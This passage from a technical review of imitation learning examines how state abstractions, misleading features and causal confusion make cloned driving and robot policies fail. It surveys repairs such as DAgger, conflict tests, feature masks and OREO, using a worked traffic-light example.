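3. In situations that call for a swerve, the divergence from the expert rises from zero to 4.32. These are only 0.1% of steps, so they add 0.00432 to the average. The slight change on the "go" steps brings the total to 0.00438.
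4. Keeping the states apart lowers the objective only if 0.00438β is greater than 0.00755, which means β must be above 1.72.

Merging the swerve state with the braking state instead gives a lower threshold of 1.56, so a separate swerve state is worth keeping only when β is above 1.72. By the same calculation, separate states for braking and going are worth keeping when β is above about 1.1. At β = 1.5, the best abstraction therefore keeps the going and braking states separate but removes the swerve. Because DIBS finds only a local minimum, a run could keep an existing swerve state at any β above about 1.47.

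If failing to swerve causes a crash, the expert crashes in about 2% of 1,000-step runs. The copy at β = 1.5 crashes in about 63% of them, even though its action probabilities differ greatly from the expert's on only one step in a thousand.

The threshold rises as the action becomes rarer. If the driver had to swerve once in a million steps, β would have to exceed about 3.3. The severity of a crash doesn't affect the threshold, because DIBS minimises an objective that doesn't include rewards. In Four Rooms, the abstract policy was about as good as the expert's once β reached 1, but that task has no rare action that is critical to success. A developer who chose β on a task like Four Rooms and reused it for driving could get a policy that doesn't swerve when it needs to.

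Removing features has the same weakness, because the backward-removal procedure of Cobo and colleagues uses a 2% limit. For the driver who brakes at red lights, the pedestrian feature falls below this limit if pedestrians appear on fewer than about 0.87% of the steps without a red light, or about six in every 1,000 steps overall. For the driver who swerves, the obstacle feature accounts for only 0.3% of the improvement. More demonstrations would make the estimates of these percentages more precise, but the procedure would still remove both features.

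A developer who knows which situations are dangerous can give them more weight. Counting each swerve step 100 times, for example, lowers the threshold for β from 1.72 to about 1.14. Weighting can't help with a danger that nobody has thought of or recorded.

### When no candidate matches the expert

Once φ has merged states in which the expert acts differently, the learner can only choose the best of several imperfect policies. Cloning may not choose the best one. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study this problem, which statisticians call misspecification. The following example shows how it can arise in runs of 100 steps:

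- **Policy A** matches the expert in 999 runs out of 1,000. In the remaining run, it gives the expert's action a probability of only 1% at every step.
- **Policy B** gives the expert's action a probability of 70% at one junction in every run, and otherwise matches the expert.

A goes wrong in 0.1% of runs and B in 30%, but the average logarithmic loss per run is 0.001 × 100 × ln(100) ≈ 0.46 for A and ln(1/0.7) ≈ 0.36 for B. With enough demonstrations, cloning selects B, even though it goes wrong 300 times as often. This happens because the loss penalises A at each of the 100 steps of a bad run, although a run can only fail once.

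Rohatgi and colleagues measure how far a policy π is from the expert by D(π), the Hellinger distance between the distributions of whole runs that the two produce. It is zero if the distributions are the same. They look for guarantees of the form

D²(learned policy) ≤ C · D²(best candidate) + a term that shrinks with more demonstrations.

For cloning with the logarithmic loss, C is about H · log W, where H is the number of steps and an action can be at most W times more likely under the expert than under a candidate. In the guarantee for plain cloning, C also grows as the permitted chance of failure shrinks, but training on several parts of the data and choosing among the results removes this dependence. If the best candidate is the expert's own policy, C doesn't matter because the term it multiplies is zero.

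The lost reward is roughly proportional to D, so it grows with √C. Suppose the best abstract policy has D = 0.01 and a run has 100 steps. Ignoring constants and log W, cloning could choose a policy that loses 10% of the largest possible reward, even though another would lose only 1%.

Another method, the ρ-estimator, keeps C constant however long the run is. It compares two policies by the probabilities they give to each whole run, and limits the influence of any run to between −1 and 1. In the example, each ordinary run counts 0.09 in favour of A and the rare bad run counts at most 1 against it, so A wins easily. The method is impractical for large sets of policies because it must compare each candidate with the strongest alternative.

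Rohatgi and colleagues show that changing the loss can't fully solve the problem. If a method adds up a separate loss for each step, its C can grow in proportion to H, at least when each step has its own set of candidate policies. In the example that proves this, the best candidate is almost perfect, so even H times its error is tiny. It is therefore unclear how much the limit matters for methods other than ordinary cloning. They also show that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can keep C constant for a family of policies similar to the last layer of a language model.

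The ρ-estimator is practical for a small number of candidates, so it could help a designer decide how coarse φ should be. The designer could clone the expert with ten different abstractions, then use the estimator on held-back demonstrations to choose among the clones. The guarantee of Rohatgi and colleagues covers this choice, so the chosen clone would match the expert nearly as closely as the best of the ten. But it may not be the clone that earns the most reward.

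For instance, if φ keeps only the light, the policy closest to the driver's differs from it on 1.4% of steps and drives at pedestrians. A policy that always brakes differs on 68.6% of steps and hits nobody. Which one is better depends on how bad a collision is compared with never arriving, which the demonstrations don't show.

### When lost fidelity does no harm

An abstraction can remove an expert's mistakes. The driver who swerves takes an unintended action on 2% of steps. A copy that always takes the most common action in each of the three abstract states differs from the expert on those steps, so its fidelity is 98%. But it always swerves when it should, and it avoids the crashes that occur in 2% of the expert's runs.

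Abstraction reduces the effect of the expert's slips by pooling evidence across states, which also lowers the estimation error. If the learner has seen each state only once, it copies a slip 2% of the time. If φ puts five such visits into one abstract state, the learner gets the action wrong only if at least three of them were slips, which happens less than 0.01% of the time. In Four Rooms, some of the abstract policies found by Abel and colleagues did slightly better than their noisy expert.

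A learner that samples actions in proportion to how often it has seen them doesn't get this benefit, because it reproduces the expert's slips. But always taking the most common action loses part of the skill when an expert in a game has to choose at random so that opponents can't predict the move. Merging states can also add noise, as in the chain, where the copy turned off a path that the expert never left.

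An abstraction can also remove the expert's habits, such as braking when a certain song plays. If the song plays on 1% of steps, a copy that ignores it loses up to 1% in fidelity but probably drives better. Supporters of compression can fairly object to measuring success by fidelity alone, since a less faithful copy may earn more reward.

Compression treats the song and a rare pedestrian in the same way. Both predict that the driver will brake, so if they are equally rare, dropping either one raises the cloning loss by the same amount. Whether dropping it does harm depends on what happens if the car doesn't brake. The demonstrations don't show this, because the expert always brakes in both cases, so a cloning learner's accuracy in predicting the expert's actions doesn't measure the harm.

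### Choosing how coarse to abstract

The best level of detail depends on how much the learner has already learned, so a fixed φ may be too fine at first and too coarse later. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, proposes a rule for changing it in reinforcement learning. The rule rests on a limit for the error in the estimated values:

value error ≤ (learning error + abstraction error) / (1 − γ).

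The learning error is how much the abstract values still change in one more step of planning. The abstraction error is how much the rewards and transitions of merged states differ, after matching each action in one state with the most similar action in the other. The agent starts with a coarse abstraction and refines it when the learning error has fallen to about the size of the abstraction error. Beyond that point, more planning without refining the abstraction can at most halve the limit.

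Rosas tested the rule by planning in tasks small enough to list every state, and measured the effective number of state–action pairs the abstraction kept when its policy first became optimal. This was 32% of the full number in Four Rooms, 16% in Taxi, where the agent picks up and delivers a passenger, and 13% in DoorKey, where it needs a key to reach the goal. Exact merging of equivalent pairs kept 95%, 33% and 20% respectively. In Taxi, the coarsest abstractions lost too much, and performance improved only at finer levels. Rosas leaves learning from sampled experience for future work.

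An imitator usually has no access to the rewards or transitions, so it can't compute these two errors, but it can apply the same idea to its prediction error on held-back demonstrations. If that error is still falling with more data, a finer φ is probably premature. If it has levelled off, as it does at 1.4% for the learner that sees only the light, φ may be too coarse.

The expert's own noise complicates this test. For the driver who slips on 2% of steps, the prediction error levels off at 2% even with a perfect abstraction, and refining φ further would only increase the estimation error. The designer can try a finer φ and check whether the prediction error falls, but for the swerve it would fall by only about 0.1 percentage points, which is easy to mistake for chance.

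## Can demonstrations show which features matter?

Choosing an abstraction by how well it predicts the expert's actions can select the wrong features. In the driving example, a policy whose only input is the dashboard lamp, and which brakes when the lamp is lit, matches the driver's actions on 95% of the recorded steps. But when it drives with the lamp off, it never brakes, even for a pedestrian.

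### When the lamp predicts best

If the learner sees the light and the pedestrian without error, it can eventually drop the lamp, as backward removal does. A noisy camera changes this. To keep the calculation short, combine the light and the pedestrian into one signal, "reason to brake", which is present on 31.4% of steps. The camera misreads this signal on a fixed share of steps, at random. The lamp is wrong only when the driver switches, so 2.5% of steps are braking steps with the lamp off and 2.5% are going steps with the lamp on. If the camera is wrong 10% of the time, the two disagree in two ways:

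- **The camera shows a reason to brake, but the lamp is off.** The driver brakes in 0.9 × 2.5% = 2.25% of all steps and goes in 0.1 × 66.1% = 6.61%, so the best prediction is "go".
- **The camera shows a clear road, but the lamp is on.** The driver brakes in 0.1 × 28.9% = 2.89% of all steps and goes in 0.9 × 2.5% = 2.25%, so the best prediction is "brake".

The best prediction follows the lamp both times. The table gives the accuracy of the best rule at several error rates, assuming unlimited demonstrations.

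| Camera's error rate | Camera alone | Lamp alone | Both | Best rule using both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 95% | 100% | follow the camera |
| 2% | 98% | 95% | 98% | follow the camera |
| 5% | 95% | 95% | 95.9% | brake only if both point to braking |
| 10% | 90% | 95% | 95% | follow the lamp |

A car that starts with the lamp off never brakes under either of the last two rules. A policy that followed the worst of these cameras and ignored the lamp would predict the driver's actions less accurately but drive far better, because a wrong reading at one step doesn't affect the next reading. Even at a 2% error rate, the lamp still improves the predicted probabilities, so a learner can reduce its logarithmic loss by keeping the lamp.

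Two abstractions can also fit the demonstrations equally well. Suppose each recorded frame shows the dashboard just after the driver's foot has moved, so the lamp matches the driver's action on every step. Then "brake if the lamp is lit" and "brake if the light is red or there is a pedestrian" both fit the record perfectly.

In general, if π₁(φ₁(s)) = π₂(φ₂(s)) in every state s that the expert visits, the two policies give every possible demonstration the same probability, so they have the same loss however many runs are recorded. Choosing between them requires some other preference, and a preference for fewer features would favour the lamp policy.

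A tie between features matters only when conditions change, as they did when Xing and colleagues swapped the camera angles in their robot tests. With the late frames, conditions change as soon as the car drives itself. The computer has to choose an action before its braking can turn on the lamp, so the lamp now shows the previous action.

### Learning many policies and testing them

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, by de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, describes the problem with a causal graph, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first affects the second. The previous state and action have arrows to every feature of the current state, but only some of those features have arrows to the expert's next action. The others are nuisance features, which can still correlate with the action because they share a cause with the features that matter.

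This graph suggests testing whether a feature still helps to predict the next action when the previous state and action are known. A true cause should, and a nuisance feature should not. De Haan and colleagues tried this on MountainCar, a simulated task in which a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley. They added the previous action to the state as a nuisance feature. On their own, the two causes carried 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information about the next action, and the nuisance feature carried 0.65. Given the previous state and action, the causes carried only 0.013 and 0.019 bits and the nuisance feature 0.027, so none of them looked like a cause.

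The test failed because the car's physics is deterministic, so the previous state and action determine the current state. It would work better in the original driving example, where the traffic light can change without warning, because the light, but not the lamp, would then add information. With the late frames, however, the lamp would also add information, and the test would wrongly identify it as a cause.

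The main experiments used MountainCar, a one-legged hopping robot and three Atari games, Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In each, two policies learned from the same demonstrations with the same network design. One received the previous action, either as an extra input or, in the Atari games, as a small symbol on the screen. The other received random noise in place of the extra input, or the unaltered game screen. Both reached almost zero error on held-out expert data.

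A learner given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to match one without it, or never matched it. In Pong, the policy given the previous action predicted held-out actions better than the policy without it but scored lower when it played. De Haan and colleagues point to a similar result from earlier work on simulated driving. A policy given the car's past positions predicted the expert's actions better than one without them, but it drove 46% less distance and had almost twice as many collisions.

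Their repair learns a policy for every possible set of causes, then tries some of them out:

1. **Train one network for all the candidates.** A mask G has a 1 for each feature to keep and a 0 for each feature to hide. The network receives the masked features and the mask itself, with a new random mask for each training example.
2. **Test some masks.** In one version, the learner acts with a mask for a whole run and records the total reward. In the other, it collects states in which the masks lead to different actions and has the expert label them. It then scores each mask by how well it predicts the labels.
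3. **Estimate each feature's contribution.** A linear model, score ≈ w·G + b, estimates how much keeping each feature helps. The learner tests more masks that the model favours, and finally keeps the most probable one.

In the driving example, a single question could be enough. Asking the driver what to do at a red light with the lamp off would rule out the lamp-only policy. The linear model matters when there are many features, as in Pong and Enduro, where an image encoder reduced the screen to 30 numbers, which gives over a billion masks. But a linear model can't express that two features are substitutes, such as two cameras showing the same light.

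On MountainCar and the hopping robot, running the policies and using expert labels both identified the correct causes. Tens of runs were enough to bring the reward close to that of the policy without the extra input. Running the policies also closed the reward gap completely in Pong and UpNDown, and partly in Enduro. Expert labels didn't work on the Atari games, probably because agreement with the expert doesn't perfectly predict reward.

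The method used far fewer expert labels than DAgger, a standard method in which the expert labels the states the learner reaches. DAgger needed hundreds of labels on MountainCar and tens of thousands on the hopping robot to do as well. Generative adversarial imitation compares the states reached by the learner and the expert. The extra input did not noticeably affect its performance on the hopping robot, but it needed about 1,500 runs.

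These results support the claim that demonstrations alone weren't enough, because both versions of the repair use new information. One uses rewards, which imitation learning is supposed to do without, and the other queries the expert. Banayeeanzade and colleagues give the expert time such queries take as a reason to record the expert's gaze instead.

In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) avoid both rewards and expert queries by changing the state in which a run starts. For example, a researcher could switch the lamp on or off at random before each drive, which would break its link with the driver's first action. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never removes a feature that influences the expert. They tested it only on two simple control tasks, balancing a pole and moving a two-jointed arm.

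The masks also work well only if each number in the code stands for a single feature. When de Haan and colleagues mixed the MountainCar features together, the reward after 20 expert labels fell from −140 to −165. In *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion in Observations*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that separate features aren't necessary. They applied the mask method to a simulated two-armed robot that passes a cube from one hand to the other. An ordinary policy trained with six other cubes on the table did much worse when those cubes were removed, and the mask method substantially reduced this drop in performance.

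The proof shows that the expert's action is a well-defined function of its causes even if the features influence one another. But a mask may be unable to isolate those causes. If one number in the code combines the traffic light and the lamp, the mask has to keep both or drop both. The robot experiment therefore supports the method better than the proof does.

### The copycat problem

A policy that sees several past frames can often infer the expert's previous action from how the scene changed, even without a lamp that shows it. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) calls a policy that then repeats this action a copycat. If a driver waits at a red light and moves off when it turns green, a copycat predicts every action correctly except the move off. When the copycat itself drives, it never moves off, because it keeps repeating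 its own previous action.

They studied six simulated robots whose policies saw only the joint positions, in two consecutive frames because one frame doesn't show how fast the joints are moving. To detect copying, they trained another network to predict each action from the nine before it. On all six robots, the clones' actions were easier to predict than the expert's, with a squared error 8 times smaller for the hopping robot and 38 times smaller for the humanoid. The robots whose clones became more predictable also tended to earn a smaller share of the expert's reward.

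Removing all information about the previous action would be too crude, because the right next action is often the same. Wen and colleagues instead remove only what the next action doesn't also reveal. An encoder turns the frames into a code e, from which the policy F predicts the next action aₜ. A second network D receives e and the true aₜ, and tries to work out the previous action aₜ₋₁. Training looks for the encoder and policy that minimise

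E[ error of F(e) on aₜ ] + λ · (information penalty on e) − α · E[ error of D(e, aₜ) on aₜ₋₁ ],

while D tries to make its own error small. Since D already has aₜ, the encoder gains nothing by hiding information that aₜ contains. The middle term is the variational bottleneck used by several methods in the first view. The table gives the average reward per run.

| Robot | One frame | Two frames | Two frames, bottleneck only | Full method | Expert |
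|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | 2,030 | 2,150 | 2,348 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,260 | 1,250 | 1,336 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 473 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 638 | 671 | 4,963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −70 | −54 | −10 |
| Walker2D | 363 | 592 | 962 | 1,296 | 2,428 |

Adding the second frame improved plain cloning on five of the six robots, so extra information doesn't always hurt on balance. But the gains in the last two method columns show that the clones were using it badly. The bottleneck alone beat plain cloning on five robots, which is good evidence for the first view, that compression can remove misleading features.

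Another result gives a reason not to choose features by prediction error. On the hopping robot, D without the bottleneck made the policy's error in predicting the expert's next action more than ten times that of plain cloning, yet the reward rose from 293 to 683.

De Haan and colleagues' method did worse than plain two-frame cloning on all four robots where Wen and colleagues could run it. They suspect that it failed to separate the features. But their own method requires the designer to know in advance that the previous action is the misleading feature, and they report that it has not yet significantly improved policies that learn from images.

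Joint positions can create the same shortcut even when the policy sees no history. Many robot arms take target positions as commands, so the arm's current position is close to the previous command. Choosing several actions at once should make copying the last command less useful, because that command predicts a long sequence of actions less well than it predicts the next one. Other misleading features would remain. The two-armed robot's policy chose several actions at once and still came to depend on the extra cubes.

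### When the expert sees more than the learner

The noisy camera is a mild case of a wider problem, in which the expert uses information that the learner doesn't have. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives the example of drones that film cars on a highway. The recordings show each car's position and speed but not its tail lights, which drivers behind it respond to.

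In the simplest version, the driver always chooses the right action, which depends on the tail light of the car ahead, and earns a reward of 1. Without the tail light, the driver appears to choose each of the two actions half the time in every situation the drone can distinguish. A clone that reproduces these proportions perfectly therefore chooses at random and earns only 0.5 on average.

A causal graph provably guarantees that a learner can match the expert's average reward exactly when the learner can see some set of features, Z, with the following property: once Z is known, the expert's action and the reward are linked only through the action's effects. The learner then copies how often the expert takes each action for each value of Z. For example, if a driver brakes when a certain song plays, a learner that can't hear the song can still match the driver's average reward, because the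 song doesn't affect the road. If the driver brakes for ice that the learner can't see, the learner can't always match that reward.

Another experiment shows that a feature can predict the expert's action and still be worth dropping. The learner could see the speed of the car ahead and whether a car to the left was braking. The expert and the car to the left both responded to the tail light ahead, so the left car's braking helped to predict the expert's action. But the car to the left also responded to the weather, which the expert ignored even though it affected the reward. A clone that used the left car's braking therefore responded to the weather as well.

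Measured as the sum of the differences in probability, the clone that used both features missed the expert's distribution of rewards by 0.29, and the clone that used only the speed ahead missed it by 0.002. Backward removal might well keep the harmful feature, because that feature helps to predict the action.

The learner has to know the causal graph to apply this test, and the demonstrations don't supply it. Zhang and colleagues also show that imitation may be possible when the graph alone doesn't guarantee it, if the recorded probabilities are favourable. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) extends the exact condition from single decisions to sequences.

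A sequence can also give the learner time to discover information it lacks. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studies hidden information that stays fixed during a run, such as a target speed that only the expert knows. The learner can eventually do as well as the expert if its observations gradually reveal this information, early mistakes can be corrected, and it interprets its own past actions correctly.

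They show this with a choice between five levers, one of which is correct for the whole run. The expert knows which one. After each pull, a signal indicates whether the lever was correct. Suppose the expert pulls the correct lever 90% of the time and the signal is right 80% of the time. The learner first pulls a random lever, which is wrong, and gets a negative signal.

- **Correct inference** uses only the signal. A negative signal is four times as likely if the lever is wrong, so the chance that it is correct falls from 20% to about 6%.
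- **Cloning** treats the pull as if the expert had made it. The expert is 36 times as likely to pull a lever when it is the correct one as when one particular other lever is. This outweighs the signal by nine to one, and the estimated chance that the lever is correct *rises* to 69%.

A second pull with another negative signal raises the estimate to 95%. The clone keeps pulling the same lever, however often the signal is negative. If the signal were right 99% of the time, it would outweigh the evidence from the pull, and the clone would usually switch levers. In their simulations, Swamy and colleagues also found that a small change in an error rate decided whether cloning eventually succeeded. In one setting where cloning failed, it was still right in only a fifth of runs after 2,000 steps.

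A learner that trains on the results of its own actions avoids this mistake. One experiment used simulated robots that had to run at a hidden target speed, and some policies received a history of five steps. The history made cloning worse on both robots. With DAgger, it caused no sharp drop in reward and eventually improved predictions of the expert's actions.

*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) covers a wider range of cases, including influences that even the expert can't see and hidden information that changes during a run.

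### Is it causal confusion or distribution shift?

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, argue that much of what people call causal confusion is unrelated to hidden causes. In de Haan and colleagues' experiments, the learner could see every variable that influenced the expert, so cloning would find the expert's policy if it had unlimited demonstrations covering every state and a network able to represent that policy. With less data or a weaker network, it makes some errors, concentrated in a few rare states. The learner's own actions take it to those states much more often than the expert visited them.

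They conclude that the learner should correct for the difference in how often it and the expert visit each state. Their ALICE algorithms do this with a simulator and the original demonstrations. One version runs the current policy in the simulator, estimates how often it visits each state relative to the expert, and weights the recorded steps accordingly. It then trains a new policy and repeats the process.

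In the driving example, if a car starts with the lamp off and uses the lamp-only policy, the lamp stays off and the car has a reason to brake on 31.4% of steps. The driver had a reason to brake with the lamp off on only 2.5% of steps, so each of those steps now gets a weight of about 12.6. Steps with the lamp on get zero weight because this policy never reaches them. The weighted error of the lamp-only policy is therefore 31.4% instead of 5%. A policy that follows the camera has an error of 10% even with the noisiest camera in the table, so the next policy will follow the camera whenever the lamp is off.

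Spencer and colleagues show that, over H steps, plain cloning does worse than the expert by at most the smaller of H·C·u·ε and H²ε. Here ε is the error rate on the expert's states, C is the largest ratio of how often the learner visits a state to how often the expert does, and u is the most that one wrong action can worsen the total result if the expert takes over afterwards. Correct weights remove C from the bound.

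They also question how common the problem is in standard tests. With 25 demonstrations, plain cloning did about as well as the expert on most of seven common control tasks. It scored 4,605 on HalfCheetah, compared with the expert's 4,487, and 3,258 on Hopper, compared with the expert's 3,554. They also repeated experiments in which others, including de Haan and colleagues, had reported poor cloning, and got reasonable results with better optimisation and different networks. The scores on the seven tasks support their claim that these tests are too easy, but the learner could see the full state, so the scores provide little evidence about robots with poor sensors.

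Adding demonstrations can help distinguish the two accounts. A researcher could keep adding demonstrations that include every relevant combination, such as a red light with the lamp off, and use a network that can represent the expert's policy. If the learner eventually matches the expert, the problem was too little data or coverage. If its performance levels off below the expert's, it probably lacks information that the expert used. Adding the missing sensor would confirm this. In the camera example, the clone would never match the expert with the noisy camera but would with a perfect one.

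Fixing the problem with a simulator wouldn't distinguish the accounts as well, because the weights also help with the noisy camera, where the expert has information hidden from the learner. Spencer and colleagues accept that hidden causes would make cloning fail even with unlimited data, but they object to this explanation when the learner can see everything.

De Haan and colleagues' results on this test are mixed. Spencer and colleagues' explanation fits well where the learner with the extra input caught up after many more demonstrations. Where it never caught up, the experiments don't show whether even more data or a better network would have been enough.

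Weights can't help with the late frames because the driver's record has no examples of a red light with the lamp off to weight. In a simulator, the learner could still find the mistake by comparing the states it reaches with the driver's, since only the learner would drive through red lights with the lamp off.

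## Can a wrong abstraction be found and corrected before use?

Developers usually check a policy on demonstrations held back from training. In the driving example, a policy that relies on the lamp passes this check because the held-back demonstrations contain the same coincidence. The lamp and the action disagree on only 50 of 1,000 recorded steps, 25 where the driver starts to brake and 25 where the driver starts to move again. A policy that follows only the lamp gets all 50 of these steps wrong and the other 950 right.

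*Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) reports the same problem in a version of the Atari game Pong that shows the player's previous action on the screen. A policy's accuracy on five held-out expert demonstrations poorly predicted how well it played.

### Conflict tests

A conflict test scores a policy only on cases where the suspected feature and the intended one call for different actions. The table gives the results for four driving policies. The third is the most accurate policy available with a camera that is wrong 5% of the time.

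| Policy | All 1,000 steps | Driver starts to brake (25 steps) | Driver starts to go (25 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the light and the pedestrian | 1,000 | 25 | 25 |
| Follows the lamp | 950 | 0 | 0 |
| Brakes only if the camera and the lamp both point to braking | about 959 | 0 | about 24 |
| Always goes | 686 | 0 | 25 |

The third policy never starts to brake, yet it gets about half of the conflict steps right. A tester has to score each kind of conflict separately, because the combined score could make the policy seem to depend on the lamp only partly.

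*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* applies conflict tests to recent robot policies. In one task, the instruction told the robot which of two objects to grasp, by position or colour. In the training data, "red" went with a downward movement, but the test put the red object on top. Every object and location had appeared in training, so the robot had already learned the movements it needed. The table shows how often each policy grasped the right object. Guessing would give 50%.

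| Policy | "Top" | "Bottom" | "Red" | "Blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 65% | 50% | 70% | 35% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 100% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Being-H0.5 | 100% | 30% | 95% | 45% |

GR00T-N1.6 scored far below chance on colours. This is stronger evidence of a shortcut than a score near 50%, because a policy that merely failed to understand colours would be right about half the time. Being-H0.5 scored 95% on "red", but the red object was on top, and the policy tended to grasp the upper object whatever the instruction. A policy can pass a conflict test by relying on a shortcut other than the one the test targets.

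Another test in the same benchmark concerned the order of steps. In training, the robot learned to pack a burger and then fries, with one burger left when it was time for the fries. When a test began with only one burger, policies went straight to the fries.

The main limit of a conflict test is that someone must first suspect the feature. Nobody would set aside the 50 steps without first thinking of the lamp. A driving policy that ignores pedestrians could also pass most of the lamp test, because it stops and starts correctly at traffic lights.

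A tester who knows only the feature a policy is meant to use can remove it and see whether performance falls. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) reports that robot policies kept high success rates on LIBERO after the researchers removed the instructions, so the policies must have been relying on something else. To identify it, the researchers removed the objects used in the training tasks from the test scenes. They concluded that these objects had been causing the policies to revert to familiar behaviour.

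Inspecting the network's internal features cannot replace such tests. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) points out that these features may contain an object's location even if the policy doesn't use it to choose an action. It also describes instructions that trigger a familiar movement instead of directing the robot to the object's current location. In that case, giving the instruction more influence, a common repair for policies that ignore language, may not help the robot reach the object.

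### Editing the input

Recordings don't always contain conflicts. If each frame in the driving example shows the dashboard just after the driver's foot has moved, the lamp matches the action on every step, so there are no conflicts to set aside. A developer can create them by switching the lamp on or off in recorded images, then check whether the policy's action changes, as the lamp-only policy's does every time.

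The 2021 study did this in Pong by covering the score display. Policies trained on ordinary images did badly when the score was hidden, while policies trained without the score played well whether or not it was visible. The second result helps rule out the objection that any change to the screen might confuse a policy because it looks unfamiliar.

A policy that always goes would pass every test that edits the lamp, so the developer must also edit things that should change the action. For example, pasting a pedestrian into the road should make the car brake. If φ keeps only the traffic light, the action stays the same, which shows that φ is too coarse.

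Images in which only irrelevant features were edited can also serve as extra training data, because the driver's original action is still right. Edits to relevant features are harder to use this way. *Same Scene, Different Task* (2026) notes that if a researcher keeps the image and changes the instruction, the demonstrations may contain no correct action for the new combination of image and instruction. It proposes learning the action from other demonstrations of the required skill.

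### Searching for the features that matter

A search over feature masks doesn't require anyone to name the misleading feature. Chen and colleagues (2025) used de Haan and colleagues' mask method on a simulated robot that passes a cube between its hands. An image encoder turns each camera view into 153,600 numbers, and training hides a random half of them on average. After training, the robot does 50 trial runs with different masks. Each run earns up to four points for touching, lifting and transferring the cube. A linear model then estimates which features to keep.

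The demonstrations always showed six other cubes in fixed positions, and the test removed them. The table gives the share of transfers completed.

| Training and mask | Success without the extra cubes |
|---|---|
| Ordinary policy | 23% |
| Mask training, random mask | 48% |
| Mask training, mask chosen by search | 82% |
| Mask training, all features kept | 2% |
| Demonstrations that always had six extra cubes, with varied positions and colours | 34% |
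| Demonstrations with one to six extra cubes, all numbers equally common | 91% |

The ordinary policy completed 89% of transfers when the extra cubes were present. Without them, it still touched the target cube 87% of the time, but it lifted the cube only 54% of the time, and fewer than half of those lifts ended in a transfer. Removing the extra cubes therefore harmed both the grasp and the handover.

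Random masks account for a good part of the improvement, since they raised success from 23% to 48% without any search. The search then has to estimate 153,600 weights from 50 scores, far too few to identify the cause of each action, so it may have found a mask that works without finding the right causal structure.

If the extra cubes are present in every trial run, a mask that depends on them can still earn full points. Leaving them out of some runs lets the search detect the problem, but it also gives the search information about the test that the ordinary policy never had.

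Varying the number of cubes worked slightly better than the search and needed no trial runs, but someone had to know that the cubes were worth varying and supply suitable demonstrations. The search added ten minutes to a training time of 55 minutes, not counting the 50 trial runs. Those runs are easy in a simulator, but on a real robot someone has to reset the scene and make sure that a bad mask does no damage.

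### Expert labels on the learner's own states

An expert can correct a policy without knowing which feature misled it. DAgger, the method that Ross and colleagues introduced, works as follows:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Have the expert give the right action for each of these states.
4. Add them to all the earlier data, train a new policy on everything, and return to step 2.

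After several rounds, the developer keeps the policy that does best in validation. The expert can also share control in the early rounds, so that a poor policy doesn't spend all its time in states a better one would never reach.

Suppose the driving policy has a camera that is wrong 10% of the time, so the most accurate rule on the 1,000 recorded steps follows the lamp. Under this rule, the car starts with the lamp off, so it never brakes. The driver marks about 314 of the next 1,000 steps as "brake". The most accurate rule on the combined data follows the camera when the lamp is off, but still brakes whenever the lamp is on.

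In the second round, the car brakes once, the lamp comes on, and the car never moves again. If lights and pedestrians keep changing as usual, the driver marks about 686 of the next 1,000 steps as "go". The best rule now follows the camera whether the lamp is on or off. The repair took two rounds and 2,000 labels because the first correction exposed a fault that could not have appeared under the original policy.

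With enough rounds, Ross and colleagues prove that one of the policies satisfies

J(π_E) − J(π̂) ≤ u · H · ε_N + a constant,

where u is again the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over afterwards, and ε_N is the error rate of the best single policy on all the states collected over the N rounds. If the expert can recover quickly from a mistake, u is small and the loss grows in proportion to H instead of H². If one mistake can ruin the whole run, u can be as large as H, and the guarantee is no better than for plain cloning.

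DAgger can't repair an abstraction that leaves out information the driver uses. If φ keeps only the traffic light, no policy can match both the "go" labels for an empty road and the "brake" labels for a pedestrian, so ε_N stays above zero however many labels the driver provides. But the contradictory labels reveal the fault, unless the developer mistakes them for driver errors.

The expert has to be available throughout training, and the faulty policy has to run somewhere its mistakes are safe. Sometimes a program can replace the human expert. For example, Ross and colleagues used a near-optimal planner to label states in the video game Super Mario Bros.

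### Hiding objects at random

OREO, the method in the 2021 study, needs no expert, simulator or reward during training. It first trains a network to compress and reconstruct the demonstration images, assigning one of 512 codes to each location in the compressed image. Similar objects tend to get the same code. OREO then trains the policy by ordinary cloning, but for each image it switches off each code with probability 0.5. Switching off a code hides every location that has it, so a whole object can disappear at once. The policy can't always rely on the same object and has to learn from the others too.

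On 27 Atari games with the previous action shown on the screen, OREO's average score was 105.6% of a human player's, compared with 73.2% for plain cloning and 91.7% for a method that switches off random blocks of the image encoder's features. A simulated car trained with OREO on 150 demonstrations completed 70% of one-turn routes, compared with 43% without it. Training took six hours instead of three.

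The scores on the unaltered games weaken the case that OREO works specifically by reducing causal confusion. Without the added display, plain cloning scored 82.0% and OREO 114.9%. Showing the previous action therefore lowered cloning's score by 8.8 percentage points and OREO's by 9.3. OREO improved the policies in both versions, but it didn't reduce the harm from showing the previous action. The unaltered games also have misleading features, such as the on-screen score in Pong, so some of OREO's general improvement may still come from reducing causal confusion.

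The driving example suggests why the protection is incomplete. OREO hides the lamp in half of the training images, so the policy learns to use the traffic light when it can't see the lamp. After training, however, it always sees both, and nothing prevents it from using the lamp too.

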